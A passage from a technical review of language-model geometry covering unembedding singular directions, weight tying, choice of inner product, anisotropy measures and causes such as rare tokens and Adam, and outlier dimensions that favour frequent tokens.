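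This is because the two leading candidates often differ along these directions. In most of Xu's tests on web text, the lowest 5% of directions accounted for 18–28% of the squared difference between the two candidates' unembedding vectors. Most of the excess over 5% is common to frequent tokens, and a smaller part is specific to the candidates in each context.

This matters for compressing a trained output layer, because deleting the 20% of directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than deleting random directions. Two earlier studies had found that such deletions do little harm to top tokens or task accuracy. When Xu repeated one of these studies on Llama-3.1-8B, the original top token stayed first in 47% of documents, compared with 68% for random deletions of equal length. Xu's prompts and scoring differed from the earlier study's, which may explain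 the disagreement.

Xu's findings are compatible with those of Stolfo and colleagues, who studied individual neurons that write to about 1% of the directions. Xu replaced everything the state held in 5% of them. The results were similar when Xu let the divisor change as it does in the real model, so the direct route mattered more in that test. These findings all concern the final state of models with up to 8 billion parameters, and intermediate layers may differ.

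### What tying adds

Under tying, W_E is the transpose of W_U, so the two have the same decomposition:

W_E = σ_1 a_1 v_1ᵀ + … + σ_d a_d v_dᵀ

Token j therefore enters the residual stream with a component of σ_i a_ij along v_i, where a_ij is its entry in a_i. The squares of these components sum to σ_i² over the vocabulary. Token embeddings thus have larger components along the directions that affect the logits more strongly, so whatever remains of the input token's embedding shows up clearly in the logits.

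An untied model has no such constraint, because its two tables can have completely different singular directions. They can still overlap somewhat. Cancedda found that the attention-sink vector lay in the weakest directions of both tables in the untied LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, but only in the weakest directions of W_U in the 70B model.

The algebra does not show that a tied model has a protected space where layers can exchange information without interference from the input token or side effects on the output, though it does support a weaker claim.

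Tying makes the unembedding read from the same directions that the token embeddings write to, but the match is exact only before the learned gains are applied. The gains rescale the final state but not the token embeddings. In the tied Qwen3-1.7B, for example, three directions barely affect the logits because some gains are close to zero, but token embeddings can still write to those directions without being scaled down.

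The match also concerns an average over the whole vocabulary that weights rare tokens as heavily as "the". In Xu's models, the weakly read directions accounted for a much larger share of the differences between the vectors of frequent tokens than between those of random tokens. If the same holds for the shared table of a tied model, these directions are more active in real text than the singular values suggest.

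Finally, the algebra covers only the start and end of the stream, not what the layers write in between. Xu measured how much states vary between documents just before the last one or two layers of each model. The lowest 5% of directions held 1.5 to 6.6 times their proportional share of the variance.

So tying gives the layers a region that starts out fairly empty and has a weak direct effect on most logits. Models, including untied ones, use such a region for attention sinks and for adjusting confidence. None of these studies compares tied and untied models with otherwise identical training, so whether tying makes the region larger or more useful is an open question. Vectors written there can still affect the output, because a large enough one lowers the model's confidence whatever its purpose.

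### Why distances depend on the inner product

Calling two vectors close or perpendicular requires an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, but the logits alone don't single it out. For any invertible d × d matrix A, replacing h with hA and W_U with A⁻¹W_U gives exactly the same logits:

(hA)(A⁻¹W_U) = hW_U

In the soup example, multiplying the second coordinates of the centred columns by 100 and dividing the second coordinate of h by 100 leaves every prediction the same. But it changes the cosine between "hot" and "warm" from about 0 to −0.45, and the cosine between "hot" and "cold" from −1 to −0.6.

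Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, conclude that ordinary angles between these vectors may be meaningless, and propose measuring them with a rule based on W_U instead. They start from the idea that concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. For example, a word can change from English to French without changing from male to female.

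They then assume that, for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, its score on one such concept is uncorrelated with its score on the other. From this they derive a family of possible inner products, and they choose the simplest one:

⟨w, w′⟩ = wᵀ C⁻¹ w′

where C is the covariance matrix of the columns of W_U. This amounts to rescaling the columns so that they spread equally in every direction. In terms of singular values, it divides each squared component of a token vector by σ_i²/V, so differences along weakly read directions count for more. For final states the corresponding rule multiplies by σ_i²/V instead. The squared length of a change in the state then equals the squared distance that the centred logits move, divided by V.

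Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA 2 7B with 27 concepts, defined by word pairs such as "king" and "queen". For 26 of them, the differences between paired words pointed in a similar direction. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, except for related concepts such as different verb forms. Adding the male-to-female direction to the final state after "Long live the" made "queen" the top prediction without favouring capitalized words.

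Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing one member of the family, which leaves d free parameters. They also don't apply their proposal to intermediate layers, where most interpretability research takes place.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this paper and its follow-up, argues that the near-perpendicular pattern appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Random vectors with 4,096 coordinates have cosines of about 0.016, so near-zero values are weak evidence. Rescaling alone can also create a pattern. In the soup example, it puts all three tokens at equal angles, with cosines of −0.5, and it would do the same for any three tokens whose columns don't lie on one line. The effect is less extreme in LLaMA 2, which has far more tokens than dimensions. The clusters of related concepts are better evidence, because chance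 wouldn't produce them. The critique also notes that the method needs pairs of single tokens, which are hard to find for a concept like truthfulness.

The argument that training does not determine the inner product is also weaker for a whole transformer than for its output layer alone. RMSNorm divides by the ordinary length of the stream, so that length affects predictions, as the entropy neurons show. Tying also limits how the stream's coordinates can change. Changing them by a matrix A turns W_E into W_E A and W_U into A⁻¹W_U. For these to remain transposes of each other, A⁻¹ must equal Aᵀ (if W_U has full rank), so A can only rotate or reflect the stream, which preserves ordinary lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is therefore better justified in a tied model than in an untied one, although this does not guarantee that angles in a tied model reflect meaning.

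The deeper problem is that the proposal weights every token equally. If two states count as close when they lead to similar predictions, the right weights are the current probabilities, which change with context. Park, Nief and colleagues now make this case themselves in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), arguing that no single flat geometry can capture how a softmax model uses its states. They add a concept direction to the probability-weighted average of the unembedding vectors, rather than to the state, and then find the state that produces the new average. In Gemma-3-4B, they used both methods to change a predicted verb from "maintain" to "maintains". Adding the direction to the state temporarily gave much of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to", while the new method moved it directly from one verb form to the other.

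## Anisotropy and whether weight tying causes it

The vectors in a language model are often anisotropic, meaning that most of them point in roughly the same direction. Some researchers have blamed weight tying for this, but the best evidence suggests otherwise for the output matrix, since tied matrices were slightly less anisotropic than untied ones in matched models. The effect of tying on residual stream states is still unclear.

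Papers use the word for several measures and several sets of vectors, so two papers can reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other.

### Four measures

Take n vectors w_1, …, w_n with d coordinates each, such as the columns of W_U. The mean cosine is the average cosine similarity between them:

mean cosine = average of (w_i · w_j) / (|w_i| |w_j|) over all pairs i ≠ j

It is about 0 when the vectors spread evenly around the origin and 1 when they all point the same way.

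Partition-function isotropy compares softmax totals. A final state equal to the unit vector u would give the total Z(u) = Σ_i exp(u · w_i), and

isotropy = smallest Z(u) / largest Z(u)

where u runs over the d singular directions of the matrix. An even spread gives 1.

IsoScore, which Rudman and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts by subtracting the average vector. Let λ_k be the share of the remaining variance along the k-th principal direction. In the version that Kulkarni and colleagues describe,

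IsoScore = 1 − Σ_k λ_k log(d λ_k) / log d

which is 1 when all directions have equal variance and 0 when a single direction has all of it.

Effective rank uses the singular values σ_k without subtracting anything. With p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j,

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k)

This equals d when all the singular values are equal, so it is convenient to give it as a percentage of d.

### Adding the same vector to every token

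Suppose the token vectors v_i have length 1 and spread evenly, and we add the same vector m, of length c, to all of them. The dot product of two tokens becomes

(v_i + m) · (v_j + m) = v_i · v_j + m · v_i + m · v_j + c²

The first three terms average out to zero, which leaves c². Each vector now has a squared length of about 1 + c², so

mean cosine ≈ c² / (1 + c²)

This is 0.5 at c = 1 and 0.9 at c = 3. With 768 dimensions, the measures change as follows:

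| Measure | Before | After adding m with c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0 | 0.90 |
| Partition-function isotropy | 1 | 0.05 |
| Effective rank | 100% | 72% |
| Effective rank after subtracting the average | 100% | 100% |
| IsoScore | 1 | 1 |

The differences between the token vectors are unchanged, and so are the two measures that subtract the average. A mean cosine of 0.9 can therefore indicate either that the tokens are nearly indistinguishable or only that they share an offset.

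The offset adds the same amount, m · h, to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. If the matrix is tied, the offset also enters the residual stream with every token. At c = 3, it makes each input vector about 3.2 times as long, so after the first layer's normalization the part that distinguishes one token from another is about a third of the size it would be without the offset. The layers can learn to compensate, but tying still creates a training pressure to control the offset that is absent for an untied output matrix.

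Partition-function isotropy also depends on the lengths of the vectors. Shrinking every vector to a tenth of its length would leave the angles between them unchanged but raise the isotropy in the table from 0.05 to 0.74. Kulkarni and colleagues mistakenly describe the measure as independent of length, and this affects some of their results.

### Matrices and states

A measurement on W_U or W_E counts every token in the vocabulary once, however rare it is. A measurement on hidden states samples positions in real text, so "the" counts thousands of times. Each hidden state also includes whatever the layers have added to the token's embedding.

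W_U and the final states can differ a lot in anisotropy within one model. Kulkarni and colleagues compared W_U with the final states at the last position of each text in small, mostly untied models. The final states had a low mean cosine and a high effective rank, and both measures changed little between training set-ups. The mean cosine of W_U varied widely, even between models whose final states had similar effective ranks.

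Anisotropy also varies by layer. *The Shape of Learning* (2024) reports that it is highest in the middle layers of decoders and varies less across the layers of encoders. Measuring only the final states would miss this pattern.

### Rare tokens

The oldest explanation comes from Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained a transformer with tied embeddings to translate English into German and found that almost every pair of word vectors had a positive cosine similarity.

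Their explanation is that the output gradient moves the correct token's vector towards the final state h and all the others away from it. Rare words are hardly ever the correct token, so their vectors keep moving away from the states the model produces and all end up in the same region. More than 90% of the words in the translation data had a frequency below one in ten thousand.

Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for a word that never occurs. If some direction has a negative dot product with every final state, the loss keeps falling however far the word's embedding moves in that direction. Such a direction exists exactly when no weighted average of the final states equals zero.

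They argue that LayerNorm makes this condition almost certain to hold. A short calculation shows why. LayerNorm first makes the coordinates sum to zero, then multiplies each by a gain g_k and adds a bias b_k. Every final state therefore satisfies

Σ_k h_k / g_k = Σ_k b_k / g_k

and the right-hand side is the same in every context. Unless it happens to be zero, the vector with coordinates 1/g_k, or its negative, has the same negative dot product with every state. Moving a word along it lowers the word's logit by a fixed amount everywhere. That is a sensible way to represent that a word is rare, so part of the shared direction may be useful.

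RMSNorm doesn't subtract the average and normally adds no bias, so it doesn't guarantee this. Yet the models of Kulkarni and colleagues use RMSNorm, and their output matrices have mean cosines well above 0.5. Either their final states lean to one side for another reason, or something else contributes to the high cosines.

*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) supports the focus on rare tokens. It reports that freezing only their vectors during training reduced anisotropy across the whole vocabulary. Earlier in 2021, Biś and colleagues showed that most of the anisotropy was a shared offset like the one in the example above, since subtracting the average vector left the embeddings almost perfectly isotropic.

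This explanation does not require tying. An untied W_U gets the same output gradient, so by the same argument the cone should form there too. But Gao and colleagues presented the problem as arising when training with tied weights, and the association persisted. In *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues introduce it as a potential flaw in weight tying.

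### The optimizer

Pushing many rare words away from the hidden state h doesn't by itself move the average output embedding. The gradient for each token's output embedding is the error in its predicted probability times h, and these errors sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the correct token's push towards h balances the other tokens' pushes away from it.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out that plain gradient descent preserves this balance and Adam doesn't. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so rare tokens get relatively larger steps.

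In the earlier "cat mat" example, gradient descent moves the four output vectors by different amounts but leaves their average unchanged. Adam's first step moves every coordinate by the full learning rate η, however small the gradient. With the final state h = (1.4, 0.2), the vectors for the three wrong tokens each move by (−η, −η) and the vector for "mat" moves by (η, η), so the average moves by (−η/2, −η/2), away from h.

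Later steps are less extreme, but the imbalance remains. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that a token's average squared gradient was roughly proportional to its frequency. A token a hundred times rarer therefore takes a step about ten times larger for the same gradient.

The proposed remedy, Coupled Adam, divides every token vector's step by the same vocabulary-wide average. The table shows the length of the mean token vector divided by the mean length of the token vectors, first for ordinary Adam and then for Coupled Adam. If all the vectors have the same length, the mean cosine between them is about the square of this ratio.

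| Model and training tokens | Relative length of average vector | Partition-function isotropy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 20B | 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.10 → 0.83 | 3.03 → 2.97 |
| 760M, 20B | 0.73 → 0.01 | 0.28 → 0.94 | 2.68 → 2.65 |
| 2.6B, 52B | 0.40 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.86 | 2.257 → 2.273 |
| 2.6B, 210B | 0.41 → 0.14 | 0.34 → 0.65 | 2.131 → 2.129 |

Using gradient descent with momentum for only the embeddings also removed the offset, though the loss was slightly worse than with Coupled Adam. Two different ways of giving every token the same step scale therefore eliminate it. This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the explanations, and it fits the experiment with frozen rare tokens. The output gradient pushes the embeddings, and Adam's different step scales for each token prevent those pushes from cancelling.

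The theory covers only the output gradient. In a tied model, the input gradient also changes the embedding table, and it need not sum to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that this explains the offset that remains in the larger models under Coupled Adam. They didn't train untied versions to check, and the input gradient could just as well reduce an offset as create one.

### Self-attention

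Rare tokens and Adam explain an anisotropic embedding matrix, but hidden states may be anisotropic for other reasons. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) studied language models that read characters or bytes and so have few or no rare tokens. The mean cosine similarity between hidden states was high in at least one layer of every model. Models that both read and predict characters or bytes seemed to be even more anisotropic than the others.

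Speech models showed the same pattern, with a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Two of the four vision transformers were also anisotropic in at least some layers, but the other two, ViT and MiT, had low values throughout, so it is too strong to call anisotropy "inherent" to transformers. Convolutional vision networks, which don't use attention in the same way, were mostly isotropic.

Godey and colleagues then tested a single untrained transformer block by adding a common vector to all its inputs. The outputs always had a slightly higher mean cosine similarity than the inputs. Attention also became sharper as the common vector grew, meaning that each position put more of its weight on a few others, but this effect was weak when the vector was realistically small.

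Finally, they tracked the query and key vectors of a BERT model through training. Attention scores are dot products between the query at one position and the keys at others. The average query and the average key came to point in the same direction in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last ones. Attention became sharper over the same period.

The need for sharp attention may cause the common drift, because large average queries and keys make large dot products easy to produce. But the drift could also sharpen attention as a side effect, and Godey and colleagues allow for both. Their experiments show that skewed token frequencies can't be the only cause of anisotropic states. One very large coordinate can also produce a high mean cosine without a broad drift.

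### Syntax and the geometry of training

The newest explanation connects anisotropy with the structure of language itself. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, suppose that the vectors lie close to a smooth curved surface, at least locally, and that syntax shapes much of that surface. Their argument has three steps:

1. Frequent tokens stay close to a typical position. In Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the more frequent a token was, the less its embedding moved between checkpoints, with a correlation of about −0.5.
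2. Close to any point, a curved surface looks flat. A vector at a small distance t from the typical position has a component of size t along the flat directions, but only about t² along the directions in which the surface bends away.
3. The gradient for a layer's weights is proportional to the layer's input. Updates along the bending directions are therefore smaller by a factor of about t, so training keeps strengthening the flat ones.

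To test this, they took the main directions of variation in early hidden states from ten models and measured how much of the gradient fell along them. In the middle of EuroBERT-610m, the gradient energy per direction was 21 times as high for these as for the comparison directions early in training, and 2.3 times as high late in training. Removing these directions also usually made the gradient more isotropic than removing the comparison directions did.

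This result gives weaker support than it appears to, because the test would probably succeed for any unevenly spread hidden states, whatever caused the unevenness. The weight gradient is a sum of products of error signals and centred hidden states, so it will nearly always be largest where the hidden states vary most. The test also doesn't measure syntax. And because Bernas and colleagues subtract an average before computing the gradient, their result applies only to the spread around that average and can't explain a shared offset.

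The first step also has exceptions in the two EuroBERT models, where the correlations between frequency and movement were −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues suggest that these models' different training task and balanced multilingual data weaken the effect.

### Comparing tied and untied models

The argument that weight tying causes anisotropy rests mainly on the Pythia models, which are all untied. *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) found that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer attribute this to the absence of tying.

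The finding shows that a transformer can be close to isotropic, but it is weak evidence about tying. The small Pythia models are also untied, and Kulkarni and colleagues cite the same paper among those that link anisotropy to these models' decline late in training. Leaving the embeddings untied is therefore not enough to make a model isotropic. Other model families also differ in data, size and training settings, so comparisons with them don't isolate the effect of tying.

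Kulkarni and colleagues trained tied and untied versions of the same models and measured the output matrix. The sizes in the table leave out the embeddings:

| Model | Mean cosine | Effective rank | Partition-function isotropy | IsoScore | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4M, tied | 0.87 | 56.2% | 0.52 | 0.25 | 6.78 |
| 4M, untied | 0.91 | 48.7% | 0.46 | 0.17 | 6.68 |
| 28M, tied | 0.69 | 81.0% | 0.49 | 0.14 | 5.00 |
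| 28M, untied | 0.79 | 74.4% | 0.44 | 0.08 | 4.97 |
| 75M, tied | 0.56 | 87.6% | 0.44 | 0.13 | 4.59 |
| 75M, untied | 0.66 | 84.6% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 4.62 |

The tied matrix is more even at every size and on every measure. The models are small, and each was apparently trained only once, but all twelve comparisons would be unlikely to agree by chance, even though the measures overlap.

The IsoScores look too low to have come from the formula above. A score of 0.08 would mean that almost all the variance lay along one or two directions, which is impossible in a matrix with an effective rank of 85%. Kulkarni and colleagues may have used another version of the measure, so these scores are only useful for comparing the models with each other.

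Most of the gap in effective rank could come from the tied models' smaller shared offset. If the token vectors had equal lengths and spread evenly around their average, the mean cosines in the table would alone produce gaps of about 7, 6 and 3 percentage points, close to the measured 7.5, 6.6 and 3.0. An untied output matrix can have a large offset without any effect on its predictions, so part of the improvement from tying may correct something that was not a problem in the untied model. IsoScore ignores the offset, so the higher IsoScores suggest that tying also makes the spread around the average more even.

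Kulkarni and colleagues offer a different explanation, that using the same token vectors for input and output forces them to be easier to tell apart. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

These results don't conflict with those from Pythia. Kulkarni and colleagues compared output matrices, while later papers cite Machina and Mercer for the geometry of residual stream states. In an untied model, the columns of W_U never enter the stream, so W_U can have a large offset while the states have none.

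Tying could make the output matrix more even than an untied one while making the early hidden states less even. Under tying, every token carries any offset in the shared table into the first layer, whereas the output gradient does not pull on untied input vectors. Measuring W_E and the hidden states in Kulkarni and colleagues' matched pairs would test this directly, but they report only the output matrix for those models.

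### Batch size and weight decay

Other training choices affect the output matrix much more than tying does. The main study by Kulkarni and colleagues covers six model sizes, from 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, with 18 training set-ups for each. The effective rank of W_U ranged from 40% to 80% among the 28M models with a loss of about 5, and from 10% to 80% among the 4M models with a loss of about 6.5. Tying changed the effective rank by 3 to 7.5 percentage points.

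Larger batches and stronger weight decay both raised the effective rank, and batch size mattered most in the smallest models. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens dominate the gradients in a small batch, while a large batch averages over more of the vocabulary.

Stronger weight decay also lowered the mean cosine. It raised the partition-function isotropy too, but weight decay shortens the vectors, which raises that measure even if no angle changes. The activation function, normalization position and choice between two training datasets made little difference to the effective rank.

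Models trained on more text also had a higher effective rank. But Kulkarni and colleagues increased the batch size along with the amount of text, to keep the number of training steps manageable, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

### Does effective rank predict performance?

Across all 108 models, those with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss (rank correlation −0.70). Much of this correlation arises because larger and better-trained models tend to have both. When Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for the training settings, the correlation shrank to −0.13, which isn't statistically significant. Adding effective rank to a model's size, compute and amount of training text also didn't improve predictions of its loss.

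Small Pythia models get worse towards the end of training, a problem called saturation. A low effective rank isn't enough to cause it, although earlier studies had blamed it. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14M model configured like Pythia-14M, except that its attention and MLP run one after the other instead of in parallel. Pythia-14M's effective rank dropped sharply as its loss rose, but neither happened in the new model. A version trained on less text with small batches had a much lower effective rank, and its loss still didn't get worse. A sudden drop in effective rank may still be a sign of saturation.

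Effective rank did matter for compression. Some 4M-parameter models trained with weak weight decay performed well despite an extremely low effective rank, but became much worse when Kulkarni and colleagues rounded the models' weights to fewer bits. The relationship was less consistent in the larger models.

### Can anisotropy be harmless or useful?

Gao and colleagues thought anisotropy was clearly harmful, because word vectors in a narrow cone are hard to separate. They added the mean cosine similarity between word vectors to the training loss as a penalty, which lowered perplexity on a small language-modelling dataset by 2 points and raised translation scores by about 1 point. Zhang and colleagues later proved that this penalty doesn't fully solve the problem. The smaller cosines may not have caused the improvements, since an extra penalty can reduce overfitting in other ways.

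Coupled Adam gives a better idea of how much a shared offset hurts performance. Removing nearly all of the offset lowered the loss by 0.03 in the 760M model trained on 20 billion tokens. In the 2.6B model, it raised the loss by 0.016 after the shorter training run and lowered it by 0.002 after the longer one. These changes are small for such a large difference in geometry, and they may not come from removing the offset, because Coupled Adam also changes how fast the model learns rare tokens.

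The effect on similarity between words was much larger. The correlation between the cosines and human similarity judgments rose from 0.03 to 0.58 in the same 760M model, and from 0.54 to 0.67 in the 2.6B model with longer training. A model can therefore predict text well even when raw cosines between its token vectors are almost useless for judging meaning.

Partition-function isotropy can be even less related to performance. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk varied the step size for the embeddings in a 125M model trained with Coupled Adam. Isotropy ranged from 0.97 to 0.01, while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. The mean of the token vectors was never longer than 6% of the length of a typical token vector, so the low scores came from longer vectors rather than from a narrow cone.

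Other work suggests that anisotropy in hidden states can be harmless. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which making the states isotropic again often brought no statistically significant improvement, and two later studies in which anisotropy did not hurt text clustering.

Anisotropy may even help. A linear classifier separates positive from negative reviews most easily when they form two tight clusters far apart. Nearly all the variance then lies along the line between the clusters, so this arrangement cannot have an IsoScore of 1. Bernas and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Mickus and colleagues for this conflict, and another by Rudman and Eickhoff in which keeping or increasing anisotropy during training often improved results on later tasks. Bernas and colleagues suggest that concentrating on a few directions acts as natural regularization, which helps an overparameterized model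 generalize.

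## Rogue dimensions and the unembedding matrix

A single oversized coordinate can make unrelated vectors look alike, and language models contain several kinds of oversized coordinates. In the final state of many models, a few of these coordinates combine with the unembedding matrix W_U to favour common words. The main study of this effect included only two tied models, and neither seems to use it. This could be a result of tying or a coincidence.

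### How one coordinate dominates a cosine

Take two unrelated states with 768 coordinates each. Let 767 of the coordinates be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the last one be 30 in both states. The random products mostly cancel, so the dot product is about 30² = 900. Each squared length is about 767 + 900 = 1,667, which gives

cosine ≈ 900 / 1,667 ≈ 0.54

Without the shared coordinate, the cosine would be close to 0. A coordinate that dominates similarity like this is called a rogue dimension.

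Subtracting the average vector solves the problem if the coordinate is always 30, but not if it is 30 for half of the tokens and −30 for the other half. The mean cosine is then about 0 and doesn't reveal the problem, but every pair of tokens has a cosine near 0.54 if the coordinate has the same sign in both and near −0.54 if it doesn't. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation fixes this case too, because all coordinates then carry equal weight.

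The large coordinate also raises the root mean square of the state from 1 to about 1.47, so RMSNorm shrinks the other 767 coordinates by about a third. In the talk *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu, a member of Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that this rescaling is the main function of extreme values. Confidence-regulating neurons also act through this rescaling.

### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

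A massive activation is a very large value in one coordinate at one token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines it as a value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size in its layer. In LLaMA 2 7B, the largest was 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2. For a short text, at most four of the model's roughly 40,000 activations were massive. These were in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

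Setting those four numbers to zero in the layer where they first appear made the perplexity infinite. Setting them to their averages over other texts left it unchanged at 5.47 on Wikipedia text. The model therefore depends on these values, but they contain hardly any information about the particular text. Later layers concentrate their attention on the tokens that have these values, so the values are part of the attention sinks that Cancedda traced in the same family of models. When Sun and colleagues trained models with explicit biases in the attention layers, massive activations did not develop.

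*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) defines an outlier dimension as a coordinate of the final state that is extreme for at least half of all inputs. Massive activations mostly fade in the last few layers, and Macocco and colleagues found none in the final states of the eight models they studied.

These categories can overlap because a rogue dimension is defined by its effect on similarity. An outlier dimension may also dominate cosine similarity, and a massive activation can dominate it among the few tokens that have one. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, for example, states at the first position of different texts had a mean cosine similarity above 0.99 with each other, compared with 0.62 for states at other positions. Massive activations probably explain the difference, since GPT-2 has them only at the first token.

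### Rogue dimensions in older models

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) reported the figures for GPT-2's first position in *All Bark and No Bite*, a study of 12-layer, 768-coordinate versions of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine of 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. They then removed the largest contributors and checked how well the remaining coordinates accounted for the differences between the original cosines.

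| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 15% |

In these layers, cosine similarity mostly compares one to three coordinates. The older word2vec vectors didn't have this problem, because the largest coordinate contributed only 3% of a mean cosine similarity of 0.13.

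Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing the coordinates that dominated similarity hardly changed predictions in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on similarity and its influence on predictions was smaller in BERT. They removed each coordinate by zeroing its normalization gain and bias, then measured the change in the model's output by KL divergence. This method leaves the normalization divisor unchanged, so it would miss any effect that a coordinate has by rescaling the others.

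Standardizing every coordinate made cosines agree better with human judgments of word similarity in nearly all layers. After standardization, the last layers did about as well as the middle ones. Earlier studies' finding that late layers lose much of what a model represents about word meaning therefore seems to be an artifact of using uncorrected cosines.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, instead looked for coordinates with unusually large LayerNorm gains and biases across the layers of BERT and RoBERTa, and kept those whose removal badly damaged performance on a language task. They found two in BERT-base. Zeroing the gains and biases of these two coordinates in all 12 layers changed only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, but cut accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows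 from another. Removing two random coordinates made no difference.

The values of these coordinates also correlated with how common the current token was in the training text. To test whether frequency was a cause, Puccetti and colleagues trained three small BERT models on differently prepared text:

| Training text | Accuracy | Accuracy without the most damaging coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
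| Separator token only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| As in the first row, with many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Flattening the frequencies almost removed the effect. It also corrupted the text and produced a worse model, which may have had less performance to lose, as Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge. The second row fits their explanation poorly because the separator was about ten times rarer, yet removing the coordinate did more damage. They suggest that this model relied more on its coordinate because it had only one.

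The same study found no such coordinates in transformers trained on proteins or audio, which have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 symbols. This is better evidence for a link with frequency, but those models differ from BERT in many other ways.

### Why large values line up with single coordinates

Little in the architecture favors placing a large feature on one coordinate. If we rotated the stream and adjusted the matrices that read from and write to it, the model would compute practically the same thing. If the shared component of length 30 pointed in a random direction, it would typically add only about 30/√768 ≈ 1.1 to each coordinate. The cosine would still be 0.54 because rotation preserves angles, but no single coordinate would stand out.

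The learned gains of the normalization treat each coordinate separately. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested whether this causes the rogue dimensions. Their model had 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates, 20 to 60 of which reached values above 6 in a typical layer. To avoid depending on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. Kurtosis was far above 3 in the original coordinates and fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the states at random.

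They then trained a model whose normalization had one gain for the whole vector and did not subtract the mean. This normalization works the same way in any rotated coordinate system. The extreme values remained, and if anything became more common. Large coordinates can therefore arise in the residual stream without a separate gain for each coordinate, though such gains can still enlarge coordinates of the final state.

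Another suggestion was that models keep large values on separate coordinates to avoid rounding errors. Elhage and colleagues rotated a finished model by multiplying its matrices by a random rotation, and the loss hardly changed. They also trained models with fixed rotations between the stream and the layers:

- With one rotation shared by all layers, the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their own computations.
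- With a different rotation for every read and write, extreme values were rare even there.

Both models performed about as well as the original, so aligned features seem to be a side effect of training and not something a transformer needs.

That left the Adam optimizer as the most likely cause, because it scales the step for each coordinate separately, which makes its updates depend on the coordinate system. With a learning rate of η, a gradient of (1, 0) gives a first step with coordinate sizes (η, 0). Rotating the gradient by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), and the first step becomes (η, η), about 1.4 times as long. Gradient descent takes equally long steps in both cases. The example shows that Adam's step length depends on the gradient's direction relative to the coordinate axes, but it doesn't explain why large features end up on those axes.

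Elhage and colleagues did not go as far as concluding that Adam causes rogue dimensions, but a direct comparison also suggests that it does. A model with 12 million parameters, trained on children's stories, reached a kurtosis above 100 with Adam. It stayed near 3 when trained to the same loss using gradient descent with momentum, which took about 16 times as many steps. Adam's use of a separate step size for each parameter is also the best-supported cause of the shared offset in output matrices, so Adam may cause both of the patterns that inflate cosines.

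### Coordinates that favour common words

Macocco and colleagues studied the final states of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They had each model predict the first token of the next word after each of 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words. They defined an outlier dimension as a coordinate whose median value falls in the top 1% of absolute values over all of that model's coordinates and all passages.

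They then set either the outlier dimensions or all the other coordinates to zero:

| Model | Embeddings | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Without them | With only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | Untied | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Untied | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Untied | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | Untied | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
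| Qwen2.5 14B | Untied | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| StableLM 12B | Untied | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| OPT-13B | Tied | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Tied | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |

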